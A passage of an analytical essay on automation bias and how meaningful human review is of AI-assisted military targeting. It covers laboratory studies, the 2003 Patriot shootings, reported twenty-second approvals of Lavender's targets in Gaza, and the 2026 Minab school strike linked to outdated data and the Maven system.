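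Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for people in the middle and 16 percent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who had identified every aircraft correctly during practice changed their answer 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had identified none correctly.

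Half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The curve therefore shows reliance on AI, not automation bias as such. Horowitz and Kahn also assumed that the public was a fair substitute for the military, because they saw no reason why people who actually do this job would do it differently.

Kahn and colleagues have since tested that assumption, and their results count against it. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, against 9.0 percent for the comparison group. Those percentages are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including rounds where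 the advice was correct. For rounds with wrong advice alone, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, the estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which they label algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates distrust. It too appears to be a share of all rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of them, so people would have rejected correct advice nine times in ten. The rate is most likely so high because it includes rounds in which participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

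The cadets also sensibly gave more weight to a well-tested adviser, changing their answers 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for an adviser still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. The young people from the public barely distinguished between well-tested advisers and those still in testing.

It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest military training and courses on AI, but say they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent correct in practice, while the public got 52 percent, which is close to guessing. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of that advantage, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The hump did not reappear. Knowledge of AI did not predict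 who followed wrong advice, but the statistical model tested only for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve.

### Longer acquaintance, and more senior officers

Cadets may behave differently with an adviser they have worked with for months than with an invented one they have spent a few minutes with. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in command exercises. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After giving a first answer, they read their assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians.

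Thirty of the 62 participants changed their answer, in nearly equal proportions for the robot (20 of 41) and the human (10 of 21). When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answer. No control group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have been ordinary second thoughts. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so the experiment could not test whether people would follow wrong advice. But the result fits the West Point finding that cadets treated advice from a machine much like advice from a person. If people do treat the two alike, some of what is called automation bias may be a readiness to take advice from anyone who seems competent.

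The evidence on serving officers is about their attitudes. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. They rated their trust in imaginary AI systems that differed in nine ways, including precision, purpose and the number of civilians killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 for systems that share control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It fell to 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian casualties. One officer wrote that AI should never make the final decision to go ahead.

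These answers are evidence that officers don't endorse deferring to machines uncritically. Lushenko takes them as evidence against the idea that service members do defer this way, but nobody in the survey had a recommendation to accept or reject. An officer can distrust autonomous weapons and still approve every recommendation on a busy night.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The standard example from outside the laboratory is the Patriot, the US Army's highly automated air-defence system. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, American troops fired a Patriot at a British Tornado jet that they assumed was an Iraqi missile built to destroy air defences, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In early April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The two incidents killed Kevin Main, David Williams and Nathan White, as MIT Technology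 Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts. In both cases the system had misidentified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile.

A team from the Army Research Laboratory began to investigate in 2004. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the general who had asked for the review was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among the crews and an "unwarranted trust in automation". Those phrases closely match complacency and automation bias. CNAS, a Washington think tank, published a later report on the Patriot by one of the laboratory's psychologists. CNAS (2017) describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. Horowitz and Kahn add that the Army routinely defaulted to the automated settings, which makes the crews' trust look less like a personal failing.

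In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) disputes the emphasis on crews and Army culture, and traces the malfunction to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. The two explanations are partly compatible, since faulty software can mistake an aircraft for a missile and a trusting crew can accept the error. But they differ on whether a more vigilant crew would have saved the aircraft. Automation bias is easy to diagnose after an accident, when everyone knows the machine was wrong. If the crew had only moments to decide and little to go on besides the Patriot's own display, vigilance might have changed nothing, and their approval would have been nominal whatever their state of mind.

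People have also died after a crew rejected a correct identification by software. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied instead on their own mistaken judgement. Ding counts this accident among those in which choices about software development were central.

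### Risk scores in the laboratory

In laboratory studies of risk scores, participants read a short description of a defendant, predict whether that person will fail, and see what an algorithm predicts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise two such studies from 2019 and describe the effect of the advice as modest in both.

In the first, Green and Chen found that people who saw a score made more accurate predictions than people who did not, but were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. On balance, then, departing from the score made their predictions less accurate. The score reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants its effect differed by race. This can happen even if a tool treats two defendants identically. If people readily accept a high score for a black defendant but look for reasons to doubt the same score for a white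 one, the outcomes will be unequal, and a check of the tool alone would not find the problem.

Green and Chen later found that seeing a score can also change how much weight people give to risk. Suppose a judge thinks that a defendant has a 30 percent chance of missing court, and that jail would cost him his job. Without a score, she may decide that the job matters more. A report containing only risk scores could lead her to detain him even if her estimate stays at 30 percent. An experiment that planted errors and counted how many she caught would miss this effect, because she would not have followed a wrong prediction.

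Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that participants changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases after they saw the algorithm's advice. The drone experiment's figure of 58 percent is much higher partly because it covers only the trials in which the robot disagreed. Over all trials, Holbrook's laboratory participants changed their answers about 30 percent of the time, fairly close to the 23 percent in Horowitz and Kahn's survey. The algorithm in the 2019 study may still have had a fair amount of influence. If it had agreed with people's first prediction in, say, two cases out of three, they would have changed their minds in about a fifth of the disagreements.

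Some difference probably remains after this correction. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol when the advice arrived, while people predicting reoffending can still see the defendant's age and record, and most have opinions about what such facts mean.

### From participants to commanders and judges

The most obvious weakness of this research is its use of lay participants. The West Point comparison suggests that their results can overstate how often trained people follow wrong advice, at least on a simple visual task. But the West Point participants were cadets in an introductory course, not commanders, and training does not fully prevent automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a study of Airbus and Boeing cockpits that interface design contributes to this bias even among highly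 trained pilots.

Because the stakes in these experiments were low, participants could have overridden the machine more or less often than real reviewers would. Horowitz and Kahn mention research in which people trusted algorithms less as the stakes rose, so real reviewers might override more often. But they might also override less often, because they can be blamed for an override that goes wrong, while no participant's career was at risk.

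Participants in experiments also get much simpler information than judges do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants receive only relevant facts, in the same format each time, while a judge has to deal with police reports, victims' statements and much else. In one well-known study, lay people predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial risk tool, but they learned after each prediction whether they had been right. People did considerably worse in later studies without that feedback. Judges rarely get feedback so promptly, and they never find out whether they were right about the people they detain.

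The drone and aircraft experiments may understate how often reviewers accept a recommendation, because participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice and so had a view to defend. A commander usually first hears of a target because a person or program has proposed it, and so has no earlier judgement to give up.

In the drone and aircraft experiments, the advice was also wrong about half the time, over ten or twelve rounds. If a deployed system is rarely wrong, a reviewer may see months of correct recommendations before the first bad one, and complacency would be expected by then. None of the military experiments reproduced these conditions, and none used a language model that could answer a reviewer's doubts with a fluent argument, although such models are now part of platforms like Maven.

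Green reviewed a wider body of research in 2022 and concluded that the vast majority of studies suggest people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. The West Point results suggest that this conclusion is too broad for trained people who can see the evidence and have a few seconds to compare it with a guide. The drone experiments give no reason to be more optimistic than Green about reviewers who can't check the machine's recommendation.

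## Reports of twenty-second approvals of Lavender's targets in Gaza

In April 2024 two Israeli sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that officers had spent about twenty seconds reviewing people in Gaza selected by a program called Lavender before approving air strikes on them. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI targeting. The publications shared these accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), which ran a parallel report. Because both reports rest on the same six people, the second does not corroborate the first.

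### Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy

According to Fortune, Lavender scored people from 1 to 100. The officers said that early in the war it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The list included junior members and made their homes possible targets too.

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Nobody disputes that it exists. In late 2023 the military credited it with finding fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). According to The Conversation, Where's Daddy tracks people whom Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families.

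Each system can make a different kind of error. Lavender might mark a teacher as a fighter, the Gospel might label an ordinary block of flats a headquarters, and Where's Daddy might place a man at home when he is across town. A reviewer who has confirmed that a man is a fighter still doesn't know whether he is at home.

### What the officers said about the review

The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army relied almost completely on Lavender and gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists. They did not have to check thoroughly why the program had marked someone, or look at the raw intelligence. One officer said that the human was often only a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

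The figure of twenty seconds therefore comes from one person describing their own work. A follow-up article later that month, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributed it to the officers in general, but the original report supports it only for that one person. Colleagues may have been quicker or slower. The figure of 37,000 has somewhat better support, since four of the officers gave it, according to *Expedient or Reckless?*, an analysis by the war crimes researcher Elliott.

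The army had some grounds for trusting the lists. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that about 90 percent had been marked correctly, and the army then allowed sweeping use of the lists. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were listed by mistake.

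A sample of that size is large enough to be useful. With 300 files, for instance, the margin of error would be a little over three percentage points, so the number of wrong files would probably be between about 2,500 and 5,000. There is more uncertainty about what the staff counted as correct. They were checking for affiliation with Hamas, which is a looser test than whether the law of war permits an attack on the person. The officers told Abraham that Lavender sometimes marked people who had only a loose connection to militant groups, or none.

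The staff may also have checked Lavender against the same intelligence it had used, in which case they would have missed any errors in that intelligence. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Finally, the check measured errors only in the list that was sampled. Elliott relays a claim that Unit 8200, the army's cyber-intelligence organisation, loosened Lavender's search parameters in the first weeks of the war. If it did so after the check, the later lists probably had an error rate above 10 percent.

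### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies most of this. In its full reply to the Guardian, it says it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources to give analysts up-to-date information on members of armed groups. It says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack.

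The IDF also says in its reply that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions. It says its procedures also require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target. According to the IDF, it does not strike when that harm would be excessive, and commanders judge this on the information they have beforehand. It accuses Hamas of systematically using civilians as human shields. It says its legal policy did not change during the war and that the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided. It rejects outright the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

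The officers describe a program that scores people by how likely they are to be militants. Such a score is a prediction, so their account directly contradicts the IDF's statement that it has no program that predicts whether someone is a militant. Other parts of the IDF's reply conflict less with the officers' testimony than they seem to. The IDF says that the list was unconfirmed, which does not rebut the officers' complaint that reviewers treated it as if it were confirmed. The IDF also describes what its directives require of analysts, but gives no figures for how long analysts took or how many names they rejected.

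Noah Sylvia points out in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, that Lavender would reasonably count as a decision support system even if it were only a database. An analyst would still need to understand how it links people to armed groups and how reliable those links are.

### Attempts to reconcile the accounts

Elliott thinks that both sides may be telling the truth about different things. The IDF describes what it designed the tools to do and how its targeting process is supposed to run, while the officers describe what people did with the tools in the first weeks of a war that took them by surprise. This reading is plausible, but it cannot explain the contradiction over prediction. Elliott also observes that the IDF doesn't explicitly deny the twenty-second review, though this is weak evidence that it happened.

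Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, have defended the process in more detail. Elliott reports them as saying that the tools belong to "a very preliminary" stage, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a "target room". Mimran says that the lawyers and the commander sometimes reject a target and send it back. If these later reviewers properly examined Lavender's targets in October 2023, an earlier review of twenty seconds might have done little harm, because they would have made the checks it missed. The officers' account implies that nobody made those checks, at least for junior militants. This is the most important disagreement between the two sides, and records of who opened which files and how many targets the later reviewers rejected would do much to settle it.

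Elliott finds it implausible that the few lawyers available could have reviewed targets diligently at the pace of the bombing. The Israeli Air Force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or about 36 an hour. Mimran estimated that at most about 50 lawyers served the command responsible for Gaza, and Elliott guesses that perhaps 10 of them were reviewing targets at any one time.

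Ten lawyers handling 36 targets an hour would have had almost 17 minutes for each. That is a short time for a legal judgement on a bombing, but fifty times as long as twenty seconds. The figures cover all kinds of targets, some of which the army probably knew well, and they come from the first four days, before the army reportedly approved the sweeping use of Lavender. They are good evidence that the army was in a hurry, but little evidence of how anyone reviewed Lavender's lists.

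A former military lawyer named Cox, who says he has taken part in thousands of target reviews, objected to Elliott's analysis in a comment below it. He says that having a lawyer review every file is best practice but isn't always possible in a large war. He also thinks Elliott trusted unnamed sources too readily. They also disagree about Fire Factory, another Israeli tool, which Mimran and Dahan describe as combining target development with strike planning. Elliott wants intelligence and operations staff kept apart, so that the people who carry out strikes don't also choose whom to kill. Cox replies that the two work together for good reason and that separating them would endanger more civilians. On haste, Elliott answers that few of the early targets can have been urgent, because Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza on 8 October.

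Cox is right that no documents support the main claims about the review. The twenty-second approvals, the check that the target was male, the sample of several hundred and the permission to skip the raw intelligence all rest on anonymous testimony. Sylvia writes that outsiders can't fully judge such claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems, but he thinks the high number of strikes makes it more likely that people did not thoroughly analyse every target.

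### What twenty seconds saves, and what it can catch

The table shows how long it would have taken to review all 37,000 files at different speeds, both in total and for each member of a hypothetical team of 50.

| Time per file | Total time | Time for each of 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 4 hours |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 62 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 370 hours |

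This is only an illustration. Officers did not review every man Lavender marked, and the army did not strike everyone on the list. Half an hour may also be too little time to review a file with intercepted calls in another language, and someone would have to check again for civilians shortly before each strike.

At half an hour per file, 50 people working twelve hours a day would have reviewed the whole list in about a month. That is a lot of work, but not obviously too much for a large army with an intelligence service of this size. Such a review would have been impossible only at the pace of bombing commanders wanted, or with the staff they were willing to assign.

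More review time would help only if reviewers used it for checks that catch more of the wrong files. Checking that the target is male can catch a wrong file only if the file names a woman. If one in twenty of the 3,700 wrong files did (an invented share), the check would remove 185 files and leave 3,515 wrong ones among the remaining 36,815. The error rate would fall from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent.

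An approval that confirms only that the target is male can prevent the bombing of a woman whom Lavender has misidentified as a fighter, but it is nominal for a man who bought a fighter's old phone or shares a fighter's name. An analyst who spent half an hour per target on this same check would remove the same 185 files.

### New testimony in 2026

Abraham and Rachel Szor have since made a documentary, *NAZA*, which opened at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. The title is an Israeli military term for the civilian deaths expected from a strike. Abraham and Szor (2026) explain in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, reported for Reuters that the officers described an AI-assisted system that found targets using data from thousands of hacked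 mobile phones. They said that the words "daddy's home", picked up by a child's phone, would be enough to trigger a strike.

The 24 witnesses are four times as many as in 2024, but the evidence has grown by less than that, because all of them are anonymous, they spoke to the same reporter, and Abraham and Szor say that their own earlier articles included some of the testimony. Some of the 24 may well be among the original six. The film does add another kind of error. Abraham and Szor write that in many cases the target turned out not to have been in the house, which a check on the target's identity would miss.

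Two opinion pieces dispute what the witnesses could have known. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that they had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, argues that the film mistakes part of the targeting chain for the whole, because intelligence and casualty estimates were inputs to decisions that someone else made. This would be a good objection to an analyst who only prepared files, but it is weaker against the officer in the 2024 report who spoke of authorising bombings, or the one in the film who says that he gave the clearance himself.

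The military has done little so far to resolve the matter. Its chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called the film "an attack on the State of Israel" and promised to examine legal action against those involved, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*. In mid-September the IDF had not decided whether to investigate the film, because its officials had not seen it. The soldiers had asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, and the threat of legal action makes it less likely that any of them will give their names and provide documents.

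### What commanders decided beforehand

Some of the most consequential choices came before any officer opened a file, including how strong a person's apparent link to Hamas had to be for Lavender to mark them. Elliott gives the example of a model that looks for men of fighting age connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Such a model would produce a very long list, and Elliott thinks killing someone on that basis alone would be criminal. Sylvia makes the same point about the level of certainty an army requires before it strikes. With a low enough threshold, a campaign could become effectively indiscriminate even if the software worked as its designers intended.

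Commanders also reportedly set allowances for civilian deaths in advance. The RUSI commentary gives alleged figures of 15 to 20 civilians for a low-ranking militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. An officer who wanted to exceed the allowance for a valuable target needed permission from a superior. The United States used a comparable cut-off in Iraq and Afghanistan, though Sylvia writes that Western militaries have tolerated far fewer deaths. *NAZA*'s witnesses also describe a number attached to each potential strike, with a baby counted the same as an adult. The IDF replies that its assessments are individual, not categorical.

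If the reported allowances are right, they could have mattered more than the quality of the review. If 1,000 strikes were planned on low-ranking men and Lavender had misidentified 100 of them, a perfect reviewer would stop those 100 strikes. The other 900 could still kill up to 13,500 civilians within the allowance of 15 per strike. Real strikes may have killed far fewer people, but checking identities more carefully would not lower this upper limit.

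One of the officers in *NAZA* had much more information than a reviewer who approved a target in twenty seconds. Abraham and Szor write that in hundreds of cases he knew a family was at home, because he could hear a television, a prayer or a crying baby, and that he then cleared the strike. Asked why, he said he understood the objective was "to destroy". He did not need a longer review or a better file to know that civilians were there, and on his account their presence was not a reason to refuse.

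Several commentators take this to mean that humans governed the outcome all along. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 Magazine that the technology is a problem, but that how the army uses it comes down to "human decisions". Sylvia would blame any failure of accuracy or discrimination solely on human choices. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, researchers who consider Lavender a violation of international humanitarian law, also emphasize what happens before the review, judging by the title of their interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Under the distinction drawn earlier, commanders who set thresholds and allowances were delegating. That is real control, whether or not it is enough, and the officers' approvals could still have been nominal.

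Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, agrees that the intent was human but thinks the army could not have carried it out on this scale without AI. He retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said it had struck 15,000.

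The pace of the strikes only partly fits this account. If the announced figures are comparable, the IDF struck about 860 targets a day in the first 100 hours and about 370 a day over the following month. The heaviest bombing therefore came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. Sylvia writes that the IDF apparently used up the targets it had stored before the war, so software may still have kept the campaign supplied with targets afterwards.

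Abraham recounts that in 2021 the commander of Unit 8200 published a book under a pen name in which he complained of a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them. A program like Lavender could ease the first bottleneck by producing names. If the six officers are right, it was the army's commanders, not the program, who excused officers from examining the intelligence behind those names.

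## Human approval before the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that Iranian authorities reported at least 175 dead. The United States has not formally accepted blame. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

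The Minab case concerns a single building, which satellite pictures establish was a school, whereas the argument over Lavender is about how officers reviewed thousands of people whose files nobody outside the army has seen. The recommendation to strike the school was wrong, and several people were responsible for catching the error.

### A school on a former naval base

The building was once part of a compound belonging to the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security in March 2026, reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school also gained blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and it had had an online presence for years. In a satellite image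 from 1 December 2025, Amnesty International (2026) saw people in front of the building and paintwork that seemed to have changed since September 2024.

The mistake concerned one building in the compound. The IRGC still used the rest, which was a lawful target, so a strike on the compound was not suspicious in itself.

The data that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) gave Central Command still listed that building as part of the base. The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people entering changes by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

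In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database. The note never reached commanders, and the people who later approved the strike had no way to see it. Analysts reviewed the building several times, according to The Decoder, but nobody updated its entry.

### Warnings before the strike

Commanders apparently knew that much of the data was old. Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

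Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, adds that senior officials received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says such warnings came repeatedly. Both articles relay CNN's reporting, so the claim still rests on one network's anonymous sources.

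Vetting by the intelligence agencies, which is optional under US doctrine, might have exposed the mistake. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command asked the agencies to vet them.

Jack Shanahan is a retired general who led Project Maven, the programme from which the targeting platform grew. He told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also thinks that targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. He said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

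Albergotti (2026) reports in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that human reviewers would normally have checked the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If reviewers saw an anomaly, they commonly requested a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. Military experts did not know whether anyone had requested one for Minab.

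### Maven's recommendation

A Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026, which drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, describes a larger role for software. According to EconoTimes' summary, military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and the Maven Smart System then recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day. The sources said that some Central Command personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on lists of proposed targets now took minutes rather than the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts.

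*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also draws on Bloomberg's account and lists similar failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. As with CNN's warnings, several articles repeat one news organisation's reporting, though Bloomberg's sources had at least taken part in the review.

The cut from hours to minutes was in the time needed to prepare the target list. It doesn't measure how long anyone spent approving the school as a target, and we have no account like that of the officer who described twenty-second reviews in Gaza. In principle, preparing the list faster leaves more time for checking it. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare a target with a recent satellite image (an invented figure), 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, and 20 analysts could finish in two working days.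 An attacker who planned the opening strikes in advance could make these checks before the war, including for a building that had been a school for ten years.

The number of targets grew from more than 1,000 on the first day to over 3,000 within days, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder cites. The newspaper also warned that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded. If CNN's sources are right about expediency, commanders could have checked more but chose to strike sooner.

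### The missing civilian-harm specialists

According to EconoTimes's summary, Bloomberg also found that no civilian-harm specialist had looked at the school beforehand, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Zhang (2026) relays The Intercept's staffing figures in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Central Command's civilian-harm staff fell from ten people to one during 2025. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supported such work across the armed forces, fell from 40 to nine. The Pentagon also stopped developing a database of incidents in which US actions harmed civilians.

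The cuts ended a wider Pentagon effort to avoid civilian deaths. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon had been moving towards implementing a plan for this until Trump administration officials stalled it in 2025.

No one can know whether a full team would have caught the mistake. Ten people would have had a hundred targets each, and they might have concentrated on sites in dense cities. But their job was to look for civilians, which gave them a reason to check maps, school listings and recent pictures even when a target's entry raised no doubt. The targeting staff were looking for military sites, and the entry described one. Losing nine of the ten specialists therefore reduced the time available for review and removed most of the people with a reason to distrust the entry.

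### Human error and the software's part in it

Early official accounts were mostly about bad data. In March, a US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation appeared to show that the US military had carried out the strike. The newspaper reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. According to Just Security, officials also told reporters that an AI error was unlikely.

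Albergotti argues against blaming AI. The compound would have been a deliberate target, probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, whereas AI at that point mainly helped to find unknown or moving targets. People missed the changes in the satellite images, and they either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because even an internet search might have found the school.

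Mistaken strikes of this kind predate Maven. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. Crootof (2026) calls Minab "yet another preventable tragedy" and places it after two mistaken strikes in Afghanistan. The first hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the second killed ten civilians in 2021, seven of them children.

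Bloomberg's later report is compatible with most of this. People left the wrong label in the database, but Maven could still have passed it on in a recommendation that staff trusted too much. The two accounts differ on what would have happened without Maven. If the compound had been on the list for decades, officers working by hand might well have chosen it for the first day anyway. If Maven raised its priority, or made it practical to strike so many sites at once that planners reached further down the list, the software contributed to the deaths even though it didn't introduce the error. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets, which gives the second possibility some support. Pentagon records of how the site ranked with and without Maven would help settle the question.

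Accounts also differ on what Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, does. The Decoder refers to earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Albergotti, Claude scans and summarises documents, and Maven as a whole can suggest targets. Neither account establishes that Claude had any role in the school strike.

Whether AI would have done better, as Albergotti argues, depends on the task people give it. Software might have detected the fence and the playground if it had compared the 2026 image with one from 2012, but ranking entries by their recorded military value does not require that comparison.

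Officials have said consistently that humans decide. Particle News, an aggregator, reports Cooper as saying that US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final call. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Maven's main contractor, Palantir, told Bloomberg that people would look back on the wider campaign as a first in large-scale combat, in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast. His claim concerns the technology's importance in the war and does not answer the criticism about the school.

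Nobody has seriously disputed that people approved the strike. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human process and did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

### Several checks on one record

The Minab strike went ahead even though the recommendation contained an error that reviewers were supposed to catch. One failure doesn't prove that the approval was nominal, since a reviewer who catches many mistakes can still miss some. The approval was nominal if the people who gave it had no real chance of catching this kind of mistake.

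The military lawyers probably could not have caught the error. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's outdated classification would not have revealed it. A lawyer could have applied the law correctly to the facts in the file and still approved an attack on a school. Legal approval was therefore nominal for any building whose use had changed since the last update, no matter how much time the lawyer spent.

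The same record determined which other safeguards applied. Schools belong on the no-strike list, but someone must first identify them as schools. A high estimate of civilian deaths would have sent the decision to a higher level, but an officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility could have estimated few. Even the computer-vision comparison depended on a reviewer first noticing something odd. Albergotti observes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they had already compared old and new images.

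The process formally had many checks, but one wrong label could disable most of them. If four reviewers each caught half of all wrong targets and failed independently, only about 6 wrong targets in 100 would get past all four. If all four relied on the same record, every mistake in that record would get past them.

People may also check less when they know that others are checking. Just Security says that targeting officers, lawyers and the commander share the duty to verify, and that responsibility does not end with the DIA. No public evidence shows what each of them assumed. But an officer might reasonably take a DIA label as verified, a lawyer might assume the officer had looked at a recent image, and a commander might assume that both had checked and that Maven would not recommend a bad site. If four reviewers each catch only 10 percent of errors because they rely on one another, about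 66 of every 100 wrong targets get through, even if the reviewers fail independently. A single careful reviewer who catches half would let through 50, and four reviewers would each need to catch about 16 percent to match that.

The commanders' case is different if CNN's account is right, because they had the authority to refuse and had been warned that the data was unreliable. They arguably made a real decision about the list as a whole, judging that an early blow against Iran was worth the risk of hitting some wrong targets. But they could not weigh that risk sensibly without an estimate of how many entries were stale and what now stood on those sites, which would have required the checks they bypassed. For the school itself, their approval was as nominal as the lawyers', and they had less excuse because they had reason to ask for another check.

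### Legal findings

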